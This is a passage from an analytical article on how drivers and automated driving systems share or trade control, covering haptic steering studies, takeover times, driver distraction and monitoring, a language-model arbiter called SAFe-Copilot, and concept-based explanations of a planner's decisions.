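A third approach gives the driver full control until a crash looks likely. Under the rule in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019), the driver stays in control as long as their input wouldn't break the safety constraints. In the crate example, the driver's swerve to the left is safe, so the machine does nothing, even though it would have steered right.

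Toyota says that in its version, Guardian, the driver is meant to be in control at all times except when the system detects or anticipates an incident. In a 2019 presentation, Toyota Research Institute described a safety envelope that changes with the surroundings. The driver feels fully in control inside the envelope, and the system nudges the car back when it nears the edge. Guardian is therefore a mixture of methods, because it prevents crashes by blending the driver's control with the machine's instead of taking over all at once.

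A guard of this kind can be wrong about what is safe. In Trautman's example, a driver trying to merge into heavy traffic makes eye contact with another driver who is willing to leave a gap. The planner finds no path that meets its safety threshold, so it overrides the driver and the car stays where it is. Without the guard, the driver could merge, but nothing would stop the panicked swerve.

A guard can also act too late. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compared a crash-prevention system with haptic shared control and with an autopilot that the driver switched on and off with a button. Eleven people steered around obstacles in a simulator at a constant 10 meters per second. Of every ten obstacles, two were invisible to the driver and another two to the automation.

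| Obstacles hit | Both could detect it | Driver couldn't see it | Automation couldn't detect it | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash prevention only | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 6.7% |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 1.8% |
| Autopilot with a button | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 3.0% |

A driver or an automated system working alone would have hit the 20% of obstacles it couldn't detect, so every kind of teamwork helped. Crash prevention did badly when the driver couldn't see the obstacle. Even when it avoided one, the car didn't get a meter off the centerline until it was 9.0 meters away, compared with 11.9 meters under haptic shared control, a difference of about 0.3 seconds at that speed. A driver who can't see why the wheel is suddenly turning may also resist it.

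The overall difference between the three systems was not statistically significant, and the drivers knew how many obstacles would be hidden. The teams also hit nine obstacles that both partners could detect, while neither partner hit any such obstacle when driving alone, so combining their control introduced new mistakes.

### Should driver and machine share the wheel or take turns?

For ten years at Delft University of Technology, Abbink and de Winter debated in front of their students, with Abbink defending haptic shared control and de Winter defending traded control. They published the exchange with Petermeijer, who looked for common ground, as *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022).

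Abbink starts with the problems of supervising a car that steers itself. Drivers lose track of the traffic, trust the machine too much, and may lose their driving skills. Airline pilots face similar problems, but they are carefully selected and trained, work in pairs, and usually have more time to react. Abbink proposes keeping the driver's hands on a wheel that constantly transmits the automation's intended actions. The driver can then feel a mistake as it begins and correct it without switching off the automation.

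A 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues supports Abbink's position. The automation failed without warning just before a curve, and drivers who had been sharing control stayed on the road, while all those who had handed over control drove off it. In a 2012 study by Mulder and colleagues, drivers with haptic guidance kept to their lane better than drivers without it or the guidance system with nobody holding the wheel.

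De Winter replies that a total sensor failure right before a curve, with a driver who doesn't understand the system's limits, is a rare combination. He finds little benefit from sharing control in ordinary driving. In one simulator study, drivers strayed an average of 7.4 centimeters from the center of a narrow lane with haptic guidance and 8.7 centimeters without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7, which could cancel any gain in safety. And when the driver tries to change lanes while the software steers to stay in the lane, they push the wheel in opposite directions.

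Abbink's best answer is that haptic control is mainly meant to keep the driver ready for when the automation fails, rather than to improve lane keeping. Engineers can also design it to avoid some side effects. For example, the study that found faster driving also found that drivers didn't speed up if the guidance weakened above a set speed.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* adds newer evidence from 24 drivers at Delft. In every automated run, the car steered toward a motorcyclist without warning while overtaking, and only the driver could prevent a collision. Drivers reacted faster and kept a longer time to collision when sharing control than when trading it. Their peak steering force was also lower. But the two arrangements didn't differ measurably in how much the driver and the motor opposed each other overall, though the researchers had expected a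 difference.

The faster reactions under shared control may partly reflect how they were measured. Reaction time ended when the driver's torque began to oppose the motor's under shared control, but when the driver gained authority under traded control. This difference doesn't affect the longer time to collision. Still, the drivers were 23 to 36 years old, knew that the automation made mistakes, and met a failure on every automated run. The traded version also lacked the warnings and takeover requests that a commercial car would have. The study supports Abbink on silent failures, but it can't show how people behave after 50 uneventful hours.

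### The one-second emergency

De Winter's strongest evidence comes from the experiment with soft and stiff motors. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues had 48 people drive at 60 km/h while pedestrians, deer or vehicles appeared about one second ahead, and the automation steered around them. For a third of the drivers, the steering wheel was disconnected from the car during the maneuver, so they could not affect it. The others shared control with the soft or the stiff motor. On the final run, the automation either did not respond to an obstacle or swerved toward oncoming traffic for no reason.

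| Collisions | Automation works | Automation does nothing | Automation swerves for no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel disconnected | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Stiff motor | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Soft motor | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

When the automation worked, the drivers made things worse by resisting it. When it swerved for no reason, only drivers with the soft motor could usually recover. Those with the stiff motor said they recognized the mistake but couldn't overpower the wheel in time. When the automation did nothing, the differences were too small to rule out chance.

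De Winter applies these figures to 1,000 emergencies in which the automation steers correctly 99% of the time and swerves the wrong way 1% of the time. The expected number of collisions is 10 with the wheel disconnected, 55 with the stiff motor and 228 with the soft one. Disconnecting the wheel gives the fewest expected collisions until the automation swerves the wrong way in about 27% of emergencies.

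The calculation behind that apparently comfortable margin starts from the wrong total. In the experiment, the false swerve happened when there was no obstacle at all. A car has very few real emergencies and many hours in which it could falsely detect one. Suppose it meets a genuine emergency every 100,000 kilometers and swerves for no reason every 200,000. One automatic swerve in three would then be false, and the disconnected wheel would cause more collisions than either of the others. The designer needs to know how often per kilometer the system acts without cause, as well as how well it performs in emergencies.

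Abbink wants to exclude automatic emergency braking from the dispute because it acts only when a collision is too close for a person to prevent. De Winter calls this removing a counterexample by changing the definition. Abbink seems right that such emergencies differ from normal driving. Most drivers can't avoid an obstacle one second away, so evidence about who should steer around it is of little use in deciding who should steer for the rest of the trip. A car could share control in normal driving and still brake by itself at the last moment.

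Petermeijer proposes choosing between traded and shared control based on how complex the surroundings are. Traded control suits simple roads where the car can warn the driver early, such as the freeway sections where a Mercedes-Benz system gives ten seconds' notice. Shared control suits places where it is hard to predict when the automation will fail. In a test-track study that used the same control software for both methods, the car passed too close to a parked vehicle. Drivers sharing control felt the motor resist their correction, but still preferred this to taking over completely.

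The proposal is sensible, although Petermeijer's curves of performance against complexity are hypothetical. Abbink and Petermeijer expected city streets to remain difficult for automation, but driverless taxis now work there every day. Those taxis don't trade control with anyone inside, though, so the argument for keeping a hand on the wheel still holds for a supervising driver who may have to correct the car without warning.

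### Turning both plans into words

Each method so far works with angles, torques or paths, and a path doesn't show why someone chose it. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from MIT and Toyota Research Institute that instead compares the driver's and the planner's plans in words. The system can either decide between the plans whenever the driver steers or uses a pedal, or ask the driver for help when the planner is uncertain.

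First, conventional code turns numbers into text. If the planner's path is shorter than 1.5 meters, the code calls it "stop". If the path ends more than 2 meters to one side, the code calls it a left or right turn. Otherwise, the label is "drive forward" or "slow down", depending on how far the path goes. The code describes the driver's pedal use in five steps from "not applied" to "maximum", and labels the steering "left", "right" or "neutral". It also adds the car's speed and the driver's state, such as whether the driver is paying attention.

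This step loses detail. In the crate example, the planner's path ends exactly 2 meters to the right, so the code would label it "drive forward". At 2.1 meters, the code would label the same evasive move a right turn. The vision-language model that receives these labels also receives images of the road, but it would start with a poor description of the planned maneuver.

Second, the system estimates how unsure the planner is. The planner produces several candidate paths at once, and the code measures how much they differ from each other (*V*<sub>intra</sub>) and how much their average changes between camera frames (*V*<sub>inter</sub>). It then combines the two:

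*u*<sub>t</sub> = (*α*·*V*<sub>intra</sub> + *β*·*V*<sub>inter</sub>) / (*α* + *β*)

If the two scores are weighted equally, a planner that scores 0.8 for disagreement and 0.4 for changing its plan has an uncertainty of 0.6. If the uncertainty is above a set threshold, the system prompts the driver to decide what to do. The score can't detect a planner that consistently makes the same mistake, because its paths would be similar every time.

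Third, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, receives the text and three front-camera images covering the past second. It is prompted to describe the scene, infer what the driver is trying to do, and then choose the driver's plan, the planner's plan or an alternative. If it picks the driver's plan, conventional software selects a standard maneuver such as a lane change, finds a path and steers the car along it.

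In one example, a driver steers left around an open car door while another car approaches. Averaging the driver's swerve with a cautious plan to stay in the lane could make the car hit the door. The model infers that the driver wants to get past the door, accounts for the oncoming car, and combines the two plans into one that crosses the solid yellow line only briefly. In another example, the driver brakes hard and glances left, and the model infers that the driver is yielding to a fire truck.

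Torque on the steering wheel can't convey these judgments. But a reasoning model usually needs several seconds to make them. SAFe-Copilot could therefore help decide how to get around a construction site, but it couldn't have handled the obstacles that appeared one second ahead in Michigan.

### What the SAFe-Copilot tests measured

The researchers first tested SAFe-Copilot with a mock driver. They wrote this driver's plans in advance and made some of them wrong. A plan was correct if it avoided a collision and let the car finish its route. They compared SAFe-Copilot with a policy of always obeying the driver and with a decision tree, a fixed set of rules that a language model wrote and applied.

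| Correct driver plans, as labeled | Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Always obey | 75.00% | 75.00% | 100% |
| | Decision tree | 58.62% | 61.54% | 53.33% |
| | SAFe-Copilot | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | Always obey | 50.00% | 50.00% | 100% |
| | Decision tree | 58.62% | 61.54% | 53.33% |
| | SAFe-Copilot | 93.33% | 88.24% | 100% |
| 25% | Always obey | 25.00% | 25.00% | 100% |
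| | Decision tree | 62.07% | 64.29% | 60.00% |
| | SAFe-Copilot | 90.00% | 80.00% | 100% |

Recall is the share of correct driver plans that the system accepted. Precision is the share of accepted driver plans that were correct, and accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct. On these figures, SAFe-Copilot accepted every correct driver plan and rejected most of the incorrect ones.

However, the last row can't describe a driver who was right 25% of the time. If recall is 100%, the system's only mistakes were accepting bad plans. At 90% accuracy, those mistakes made up 10% of all cases. At 80% precision, the system accepted four correct plans for every bad one, so correct plans made up 40% of all cases. In a set of 30, that would be 12 correct plans and three bad plans that the system accepted.

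The decision tree's figures have a similar problem. In every row, they fit a set of 29 cases in which the driver was right 15 times (about 52%). The two methods therefore seem to have faced different mixtures of good and bad plans in two of the three rows, which makes the comparison unreliable and leaves the system's performance with a very poor driver unknown. In the last row, the system accepted about one bad plan in six. At that rate, its precision would be about 67% instead of 80% if only a quarter of the plans were correct.

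The perfect recall is encouraging, but it comes from very few cases. A system that accepts 15 out of 15 correct plans could still wrongly reject as many as 18% of correct plans in the long run.

The team then showed 40 scenarios to 38 people in an online survey. Participants saw the same three images as the model, with a text description, and the team reports that 92% agreed with the model's decisions. In the detailed answers, 76.9% would have proposed the same plan, 8.8% thought the model's plan was better, and 6.6% had a better plan but found the model's acceptable. The 92% appears to include all three groups. Another 5.3% found the model's plan unacceptable, and the rest were unsure.

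This shows that the decisions usually looked reasonable to people with time to think, but not that they were safe. The respondents weren't driving and knew only what was in the images and text. Both they and the model would have missed a cyclist hidden from the camera. The respondents were also young, with an average age of 26.5 and 3.3 years of driving experience.

The third test used 180 scenarios from Bench2Drive, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. In this test, the system prompted for human input when the underlying planner, VAD, was uncertain.

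| | VAD alone | VAD with SAFe-Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 46.11% | 38.89% |
| Route completion | 65.53% | 74.19% |
| Combined score | 43.74 | 55.97 |

Collisions fell from 83 to 70, but a car that crashes in 39% of scenarios is still unusable. A better planner might reduce collisions far more than better teamwork would. If the two sets of runs were independent, the difference of 13 collisions could be due to chance. Comparing the same scenarios with and without help would be more sensitive, but it would require counting how many improved and how many got worse.

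It is also unclear how much the language model contributed. SAFe-Copilot received human input that VAD alone didn't have, so some improvement would be likely even if the car had just followed that input. SAFe-Copilot wasn't compared with a car that requests input at the same moments and always follows it. The uncertainty score identified 90% of the cases where the planner needed help, so the system wouldn't have requested input in the other 10%.

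No live driver took part in any of these tests. A real driver might answer late, misunderstand the request, or respond to what the car does next. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge they still need more extensive tests with people in the loop and a way for the system to verify its chosen plan.

### When the model misreads the driver

A driver who brakes hard on an apparently empty street may have panicked, or may have seen a child behind a parked van. The pedal reading is the same in both cases, so if the child is hidden from the camera, a model that infers the most plausible explanation will probably infer panic.

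Being right most of the time isn't enough to justify overruling the driver. Suppose that in 95 of 100 such cases the driver has overreacted, and in the other five there really is a child. A model that always overrides the brake is right 95 times but drives on toward five children. Always obeying the brake is clearly better, even though it means 95 unnecessary stops, a few of which might lead to a rear-end collision.

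The consequences of a wrong guess also depend on how the car combines the inputs. With haptic control and a weak motor, the driver can feel the mistaken push and overcome it. With a stiff motor, the driver may notice the mistake and still crash, as most did in the Michigan experiment. A system that chooses between whole plans can replace the driver's action completely, and the driver may discover this only when the car fails to respond.

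A merged plan could be even more confusing, because it matches neither what the driver was doing nor what the planner had announced. Suppose the driver steers left around the open door and the car moves left less than expected. The driver will probably turn the wheel further. The model then has to determine whether the driver is making the same request more strongly or reacting to the model's correction. If it misinterprets this too, the driver and the car could keep correcting each other as the car approaches the door.

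Drivers can't easily tell from the feel of the wheel whether the model has inferred their intention correctly. In the Delft study, people felt better understood when the motor resisted them less, even though the controller followed a fixed path and did not infer their intentions at all.

It would be safer to let the model's power to overrule the driver depend on whether the driver is braking, accelerating or steering. The model should be able to add braking but not cancel the driver's. It could refuse to accelerate into a stopped car, although a driver trying to get off a railroad crossing may need to accelerate through a barrier. Steering is harder, because both obeying and ignoring a swerve can kill someone. The car should resist a swerve only when its sensors directly detect something in the driver's path, such as an oncoming truck, and not because the language model failed to identify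 a good reason for it.

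## Letting the person interrupt and take over

Sometimes the person wants to end the car's plan instead of adjusting it. They can do this by speaking, pressing a button, steering or using a pedal, and any of these may leave the software with an unfinished instruction. If the instruction was to overtake a truck, someone who says "wait" probably still wants to overtake, but someone who says "forget it" doesn't. Braking could mean either, so the designer has to decide in advance whether it pauses or cancels the instruction.

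The following rules would suit most requests:

| What the person does | What the car does | What happens to the unfinished instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels it ("forget the overtake") | Drives on as if nobody had asked | The car deletes it |
| Pauses it ("not yet") | Stays in its lane | The car keeps it for perhaps 30 seconds, then deletes it |
| Asks for a stop | Slows down and heads for a suitable place | The car deletes any maneuver but keeps the destination |
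| Overrides the car with the wheel or brake | Gives up control at once | The car deletes any maneuver but keeps the destination |
| Takes over because the car asked | Hands over once the driver is steering or braking | The car states what it was doing, then deletes any maneuver |

The system can keep the destination after an override because the screen shows it when the driver switches the system back on. It can also keep "drive gently", but it should drop "hurry", since the driver may have braked because the car was going too fast.

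The accelerator needs its own rule. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, note that braking commonly switches off a car's automatic speed control, while pressing the accelerator may override it or switch it off, depending on the car. A driver who accelerates halfway through an overtake is usually helping to complete it, so the car should keep the instruction to overtake.

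"Stop" is the hardest word to interpret. In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026), drivers could end a conversation with Google's Gemini Live by saying "stop". In a car that takes driving instructions, the word could also mean "abandon the lane change" or "stop the car". When any request might mean "stop", the car should slow gently in its lane while the system checks what the person meant.

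### The lane change that comes back

Suppose a supervising driver is traveling at 30 meters per second (108 km/h) behind a truck and says "pass this truck". The language model writes a script, like those in Liu and colleagues' framework, for the car to change to the left lane once the gap there exceeds 20 meters, then accelerate, then keep to its lane. The gap opens and the car begins to move over. A second later the driver sees brake lights far ahead in the left lane. The driver brakes and steers back behind the truck, and the system disengages.

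Ten seconds later, the driver switches the system on again. The script finds that the lane change is incomplete and the gap is more than 20 meters, so the car starts moving left. Both checks are correct, but the script has no record that the driver braked. The driver assumed the request was over and may take a moment to understand why the car is moving toward the slow traffic. Jev-AD keeps a request active until the car has completed it, which would cause the same problem in a car with a brake pedal.

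It could go wrong even sooner if braking switches off only the speed control. The steering could then continue the lane change, taking the car into the faster lane while the driver is slowing down.

A driver who brakes after asking the car to pass a truck might mean "not now", "not at all", or "slow down but carry on". The car doesn't have to determine which. Braking should delete the request, because if that's wrong the driver only has to repeat three words, whereas wrongly keeping the request would cause an unwanted lane change at highway speed. Switching the system back on shouldn't restore the maneuver. Once the traffic is calm, the car could ask "Still want to pass the truck?" and treat silence as a no.

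The car should delete the maneuver at the driver's first input, without waiting for the system to disengage. Wang and Zhou found that drivers began braking or steering before the system disengaged in 65.6% of takeovers that involved either action. The median interval was only 0.08 seconds, but a script could still start its next step in that time.

### Words are slower than pedals

Suppose it takes 1.5 seconds to say "no, stay in this lane" and another second for the car to process the words and respond. At 30 meters per second, the car travels 75 meters before it responds. If the driver's foot instead reaches the brake in 0.3 seconds, the car travels 9 meters before the driver begins braking.

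Suppose there is stationary traffic 100 meters ahead. Once the car starts braking hard, at 8 meters per second squared, it needs 56 meters to stop. If the person presses the brake pedal, the car stops after about 65 meters. If they give a spoken correction instead, the car has only 25 meters left when it starts braking, and it hits the traffic at about 22 meters per second (80 km/h).

Faster software can't solve this, because the car travels 45 meters while the driver is still speaking the sentence. If the driver shouted "stop" instead, and the word took 0.4 seconds to say and 0.3 seconds to process, the car would travel only 21 meters, so it's worth having the car slow down as soon as it detects the word. But the microphone might not pick up the word the first time, a problem that a pedal doesn't have.

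Speech is also a poor way to abort a maneuver. If a lane change takes five seconds and the driver starts to object just as it begins, the correction takes effect 2.5 seconds later, when the car is halfway across the line. The car must then finish or go back, whichever is safer. When parking at 2 meters per second, the car travels 5 meters during the same delay, which is acceptable if the driver wants a different space but too far if a child is behind the car.

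Speech suits interventions that can wait at least about three seconds, such as cancelling or postponing a maneuver that hasn't begun, changing the route or driving style, or asking for a stop at the next suitable place. Avoiding a collision, correcting the steering and aborting a maneuver already under way need physical controls, backed up by automatic emergency braking. A driver also shouldn't be able to complete a takeover by speech, because saying "I've got it" doesn't show that anyone is holding the wheel.

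### How long a takeover takes

The 0.3 seconds above applies to a driver who has already noticed the problem. Most research on takeovers measures how long people need after the car asks them to drive, as it does at Level 3. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way.

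A 2019 meta-analysis covered 520 cases and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 30 meters per second, a car would travel 82 meters in the average time and 594 meters in the longest mean time. In 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds, so simulator results may not transfer well to the road.

In one experiment covered by the review, younger drivers took over in an average of 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation changed the average by less than 0.4 seconds at every traffic density, for both younger and older drivers. This suggests that a driver's conversation with the car may delay a takeover less than busy traffic does.

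Designers shouldn't plan around the average takeover time, because some drivers take far longer. Liang and colleagues recommend predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. Earlier warning improves takeovers up to a point, but drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Spoken instructions can sometimes help with the timing. If the driver says "take the next exit" and the system can't drive beyond that exit, the car can tell the driver when it accepts the instruction.

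A supervising driver often gets no request to take over and has to notice the problem. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 real takeovers by 364 drivers and analyzed 6,206 of them, excluding those where the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 2,031 cases, the car was approaching a vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

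This doesn't mean that taking over made things worse. Drivers tend to intervene when a situation is already deteriorating, and braking takes time to work. If the gap is *s* and the closing speed is *c*, the time to collision keeps falling until the car is slowing, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than

*c*² / *s*

With a gap of 30 meters and a closing speed of 10 meters per second, the vehicle must brake at 3.3 meters per second squared to keep the time to collision from falling. Half that braking would just avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead kept its speed, although the time to collision would fall at first.

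The results show that the danger often continues after the driver takes over, so the car shouldn't withdraw its protection at that moment. Suppose the automation is braking at 4 meters per second squared and the driver touches the brake pedal lightly, asking for 2. An immediate handover would halve the braking. The car should apply the stronger of the two until the gap stops closing, unless the driver deliberately accelerates.

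### What supervising drivers do with their attention

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes two month-long studies by MIT's AgeLab and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group. In the first, 29 people drove a 2017 Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than off. Of the three groups of drivers, two became more distracted in the second half of the month, and the third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

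In the second study, 14 people with no experience of such systems drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car gave them 3,858 attention warnings. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before a reminder escalated. As the month went on, they also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the reminders.

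Both cars are old, and that Tesla judged attention only with a torque sensor in the steering wheel. But in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) also conclude from real driving that people tend to shift their attention away from the road when Level 2 automation is on. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* uses 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off, and shows longer glances away from the road while it was on.

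It's less clear how many crashes this causes. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that partial automation prevents collisions. Distraction may be cancelling out a real benefit, or the systems may never have had much benefit.

### Not knowing what the car will do

Mode confusion occurs when the driver is wrong about what the automation is doing or how it will respond. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey in which most owners believed they could make small steering corrections without switching their system off, whether or not the system allowed it. Drivers whose systems did allow it were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most people nervous. This is evidence for letting drivers share the steering, although the survey measured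 what people said they would do rather than what they did.

Spoken instructions create more ways for a driver to be confused about who is in control. A driver might nudge the wheel during a requested lane change and expect the car to continue, when the nudge has switched off the automated steering. The car would then be halfway into the next lane with nobody steering. After an intervention, the car should therefore announce who is driving and what has happened to the request, for example "You're steering. Overtake cancelled."

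Drivers can also misunderstand why an assistant is speaking. In a test reported in *Small Talk, Big Impact* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one participant instinctively touched the steering wheel when a conversational assistant first spoke, then relaxed after realizing it wasn't a takeover request. The opposite mistake, treating a takeover request as small talk, would be much more dangerous. An urgent request should have its own alarm and vibration, and the assistant should stop talking when the alarm sounds.

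### Does talking to the car distract the driver?

Monk and colleagues, from Google and the consulting firm Exponent, recruited 32 people to drive an ordinary car on public roads in Maryland. A device on the driver's collarbone vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a switch on one finger in response. People miss more of these vibrations when they are concentrating on something else.

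| What the driver was doing | Signals missed |
|---|---|
| Following directions on a screen | 28.7% |
| Hands-free phone call | 43.1% |
| Single request to Gemini Live | 44.5% |
| Longer conversation with Gemini Live | 43.0% |
| Arithmetic while memorizing words | 52.3% |

Talking to Gemini was about as demanding as a phone call. Studies of real driving haven't linked hands-free calls to more crashes, perhaps because drivers compensate by slowing down or leaving more space. Longer conversations with Gemini didn't increase the load, and the average glance at the screen stayed well below the two-second limit in US guidelines. Monk and colleagues conclude that their results support using such assistants in cars.

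The results are less reassuring for spoken driving instructions. The single request most resembles an instruction like "pass this truck", and its miss rate did not differ significantly from that of the memory task, which the team had chosen as an example of high mental load. Drivers also had to tap the screen twice to start each conversation. They drove by hand at no more than 45 miles per hour, and Gemini had no control over the car. Someone whose spoken instructions control the car may watch the road more closely to see what happens, or may stop watching because the car seems to be handling the driving.

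Conversation can also help people stay alert, because they get sleepy when they have nothing to do. Cockram and colleagues had 40 people ride around a closed track in a Level 3 prototype. After about 45 minutes, 25 of them had a two-minute conversation with Zoe, an assistant based on ChatGPT that asked what they could see around them. On a sleepiness scale from 1 to 9, their average fell from 4.52 to 3.40. For the 15 people who had no conversation, it rose from 4.07 to 4.67.

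Cockram and colleagues didn't analyze how well the participants took over the car at the end, but they cite an earlier study in which people with a voice assistant were 39% more likely to take over successfully. Speaking may be an important part of the benefit. In simulated night drives described in ETSC's *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes*, repeating phrases and answering questions kept drivers more alert than listening did.

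The conversation doesn't have to be spoken. *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* (Shipman, 2025) describes two simulator experiments at North Carolina State University, each with 24 people. The car beeped and displayed questions such as "Is the speed limit still 55 miles per hour?" In the first experiment, people who answered these questions took over more promptly, and even questions about breakfast helped a little. In the second, the researchers paid people to solve anagrams on their phones, and the questions made almost no difference.

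A few words about the road can restore a bored driver's attention but can't draw a driver away from an absorbing phone. In *Driver Assistant*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to persuade Level 3 drivers more directly, using a language model that advised them about their other activities based on road conditions. They report that it sustained drivers' attention with less mental effort.

### A car that obeys too well

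A car that follows instructions reliably gives its driver less reason to watch. Suppose it makes one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 requests and the driver catches 95% of those mistakes. That leaves 50 uncaught mistakes in a million requests. If engineers make the car five times as reliable and the driver relaxes enough to catch only 80%, 40 uncaught mistakes remain. If the driver catches only 70%, 60 remain, which makes the car more dangerous than it was before the improvement.

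The Volvo and Tesla studies make this pattern believable, since people became more distracted or better at managing the warnings as they gained experience. Spoken instructions might make it worse, because a car that answers "moving left after the white van" sounds as though it has assessed the whole situation, when it may only have parsed the request.

However, in the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, drivers had a higher mental workload with Level 2 automation than without it. The researchers suggest that these drivers may have been paying more attention to the road. Their results also suggest that workload falls after six to eight weeks of practice with the car, although the change depended on the type of road.

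The AAA Foundation study used the same kind of signal-detection task as Monk and colleagues, who treated a higher workload as a sign of distraction. Both interpretations are possible, because the task measures how occupied people are but not what occupies them. Eye tracking would help tell them apart, though a driver can look at the road without noticing much.

Giving instructions may keep a driver involved. Someone who asks to pass a truck has noticed the truck, and the North Carolina experiment suggests that drivers take over better when questions make them think about the road. None of these studies compared drivers who instructed an automated car by voice with drivers who only supervised it. We think the loss of attention matters more over months of use than the benefits of conversation, because the loss appeared in real driving and the benefits come from short trials.

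### Monitoring the driver

The car can partly compensate by checking that the driver is paying attention before it acts on a request. It might begin a lane change requested by voice only if a camera shows that the driver has looked at the road and toward the new lane in the past few seconds. Otherwise, it would stay in its lane and say "check your left". This check is tied to the maneuver, unlike a periodic reminder to touch the wheel.

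The Tesla study shows how such a check could fail. About half of the warnings went to drivers who had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough for the sensor, while other drivers met the system's requirement with quick nudges. IIHS president David Harkey said that if people learn that attention means nudging the wheel, "that's exactly what they'll do". Drivers could likewise learn to flick their eyes to the left without looking for a motorcycle, because a camera, though harder to fool than a torque sensor, still only measures where the eyes point.

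Driver monitoring should therefore limit which requests the car accepts, as well as trigger warnings. If a driver has repeatedly looked away, the car could refuse spoken requests to overtake for the rest of the trip but still accept requests to slow down or stop. Tesla's version 15 does the opposite, monitoring attention less strictly in its faster profiles.

### Explaining what the car is doing

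An explanation can help a supervising driver if it reveals a weakness the driver wouldn't otherwise notice. A recent example is the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, which Nature published in September 2026.

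CW-Net sits in the middle of a neural-network planner and converts the planner's internal signals into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The final stage of the planner has to use those concepts to choose a path. The concepts on the display therefore contribute to the decision, whereas a language model's written explanation may have no such connection with the path. The team trained CW-Net on 130 million examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that driving performance changed by less than 1%.

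In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the team removed the cone. The display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist.

In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, so its behavior looked correct. But the display showed that the planner wasn't taking the cyclist into account. The car stopped only because a separate emergency system braked when it got too close. After seeing this, the safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist. A driver without the display would have had good reason to trust the car more after each stop.

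In a larger online study using scenes from Las Vegas, the explanations also made people significantly better at predicting what the car would do. But predicting a car's behavior is easier than stopping it in time. The track test used an experienced safety driver, and a driver would have to look away from the road to read the concepts CW-Net showed on a screen. The tests show that explanations can correct a driver's expectations, but they don't show that explanations would help an ordinary driver in an emergency.

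Reading explanations aloud would free the driver's eyes but take longer. At 30 meters per second, a car travels 60 meters during a two-second sentence, so it should explain a requested maneuver before starting it. In an emergency, it should brake first and explain afterward, if at all.

*When2Talk* (2026) summarizes research that suggests explaining why a car acts improves understanding and trust more than describing the action, and that speech can also increase trust. But more trust isn't always good for a supervising driver. The cyclist example was useful because it made the driver trust the planner less.

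In *What did my car say (2025)*, 232 people judged simulated rides, some with mistakes in the explanations. The mistakes made people less comfortable relying on the car and lowered their ratings of its driving, even though the driving was identical. Wrong explanations might therefore lead a supervising driver to intervene when the car is doing the right thing. The car should say nothing if it can't give a reliable reason, and use short factual messages such as "waiting for a gap" for routine delays.

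### When there is no wheel

A passenger can't override a car that has no steering wheel or pedals. Detjen, Geisler and Schneegass (2020), in *Maneuver-based Driving for Intervention in Autonomous Cars*, suggested that people in such cars could still intervene by requesting maneuvers, such as stopping at the next parking lot. But the car may refuse or delay the maneuver. A passenger who thinks something is wrong can then only call for help or ask the car to stop.

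Interrupting the planner and taking over from it each need a physical button as well as a voice command. A passenger who is choking can't speak, and a frightened one may use words the software doesn't recognize. The buttons should also work when the language model has failed.

A stop button shouldn't always stop the car immediately. Suppose a taxi halts in a freeway lane, and a driver approaching at 30 meters per second realizes it has stopped from 100 meters away. If the driver takes two seconds to react, 40 meters remain for braking. Braking at 8 meters per second squared, the driver hits the taxi at about 16 meters per second (58 km/h). A passenger who had stepped out would be in greater danger.

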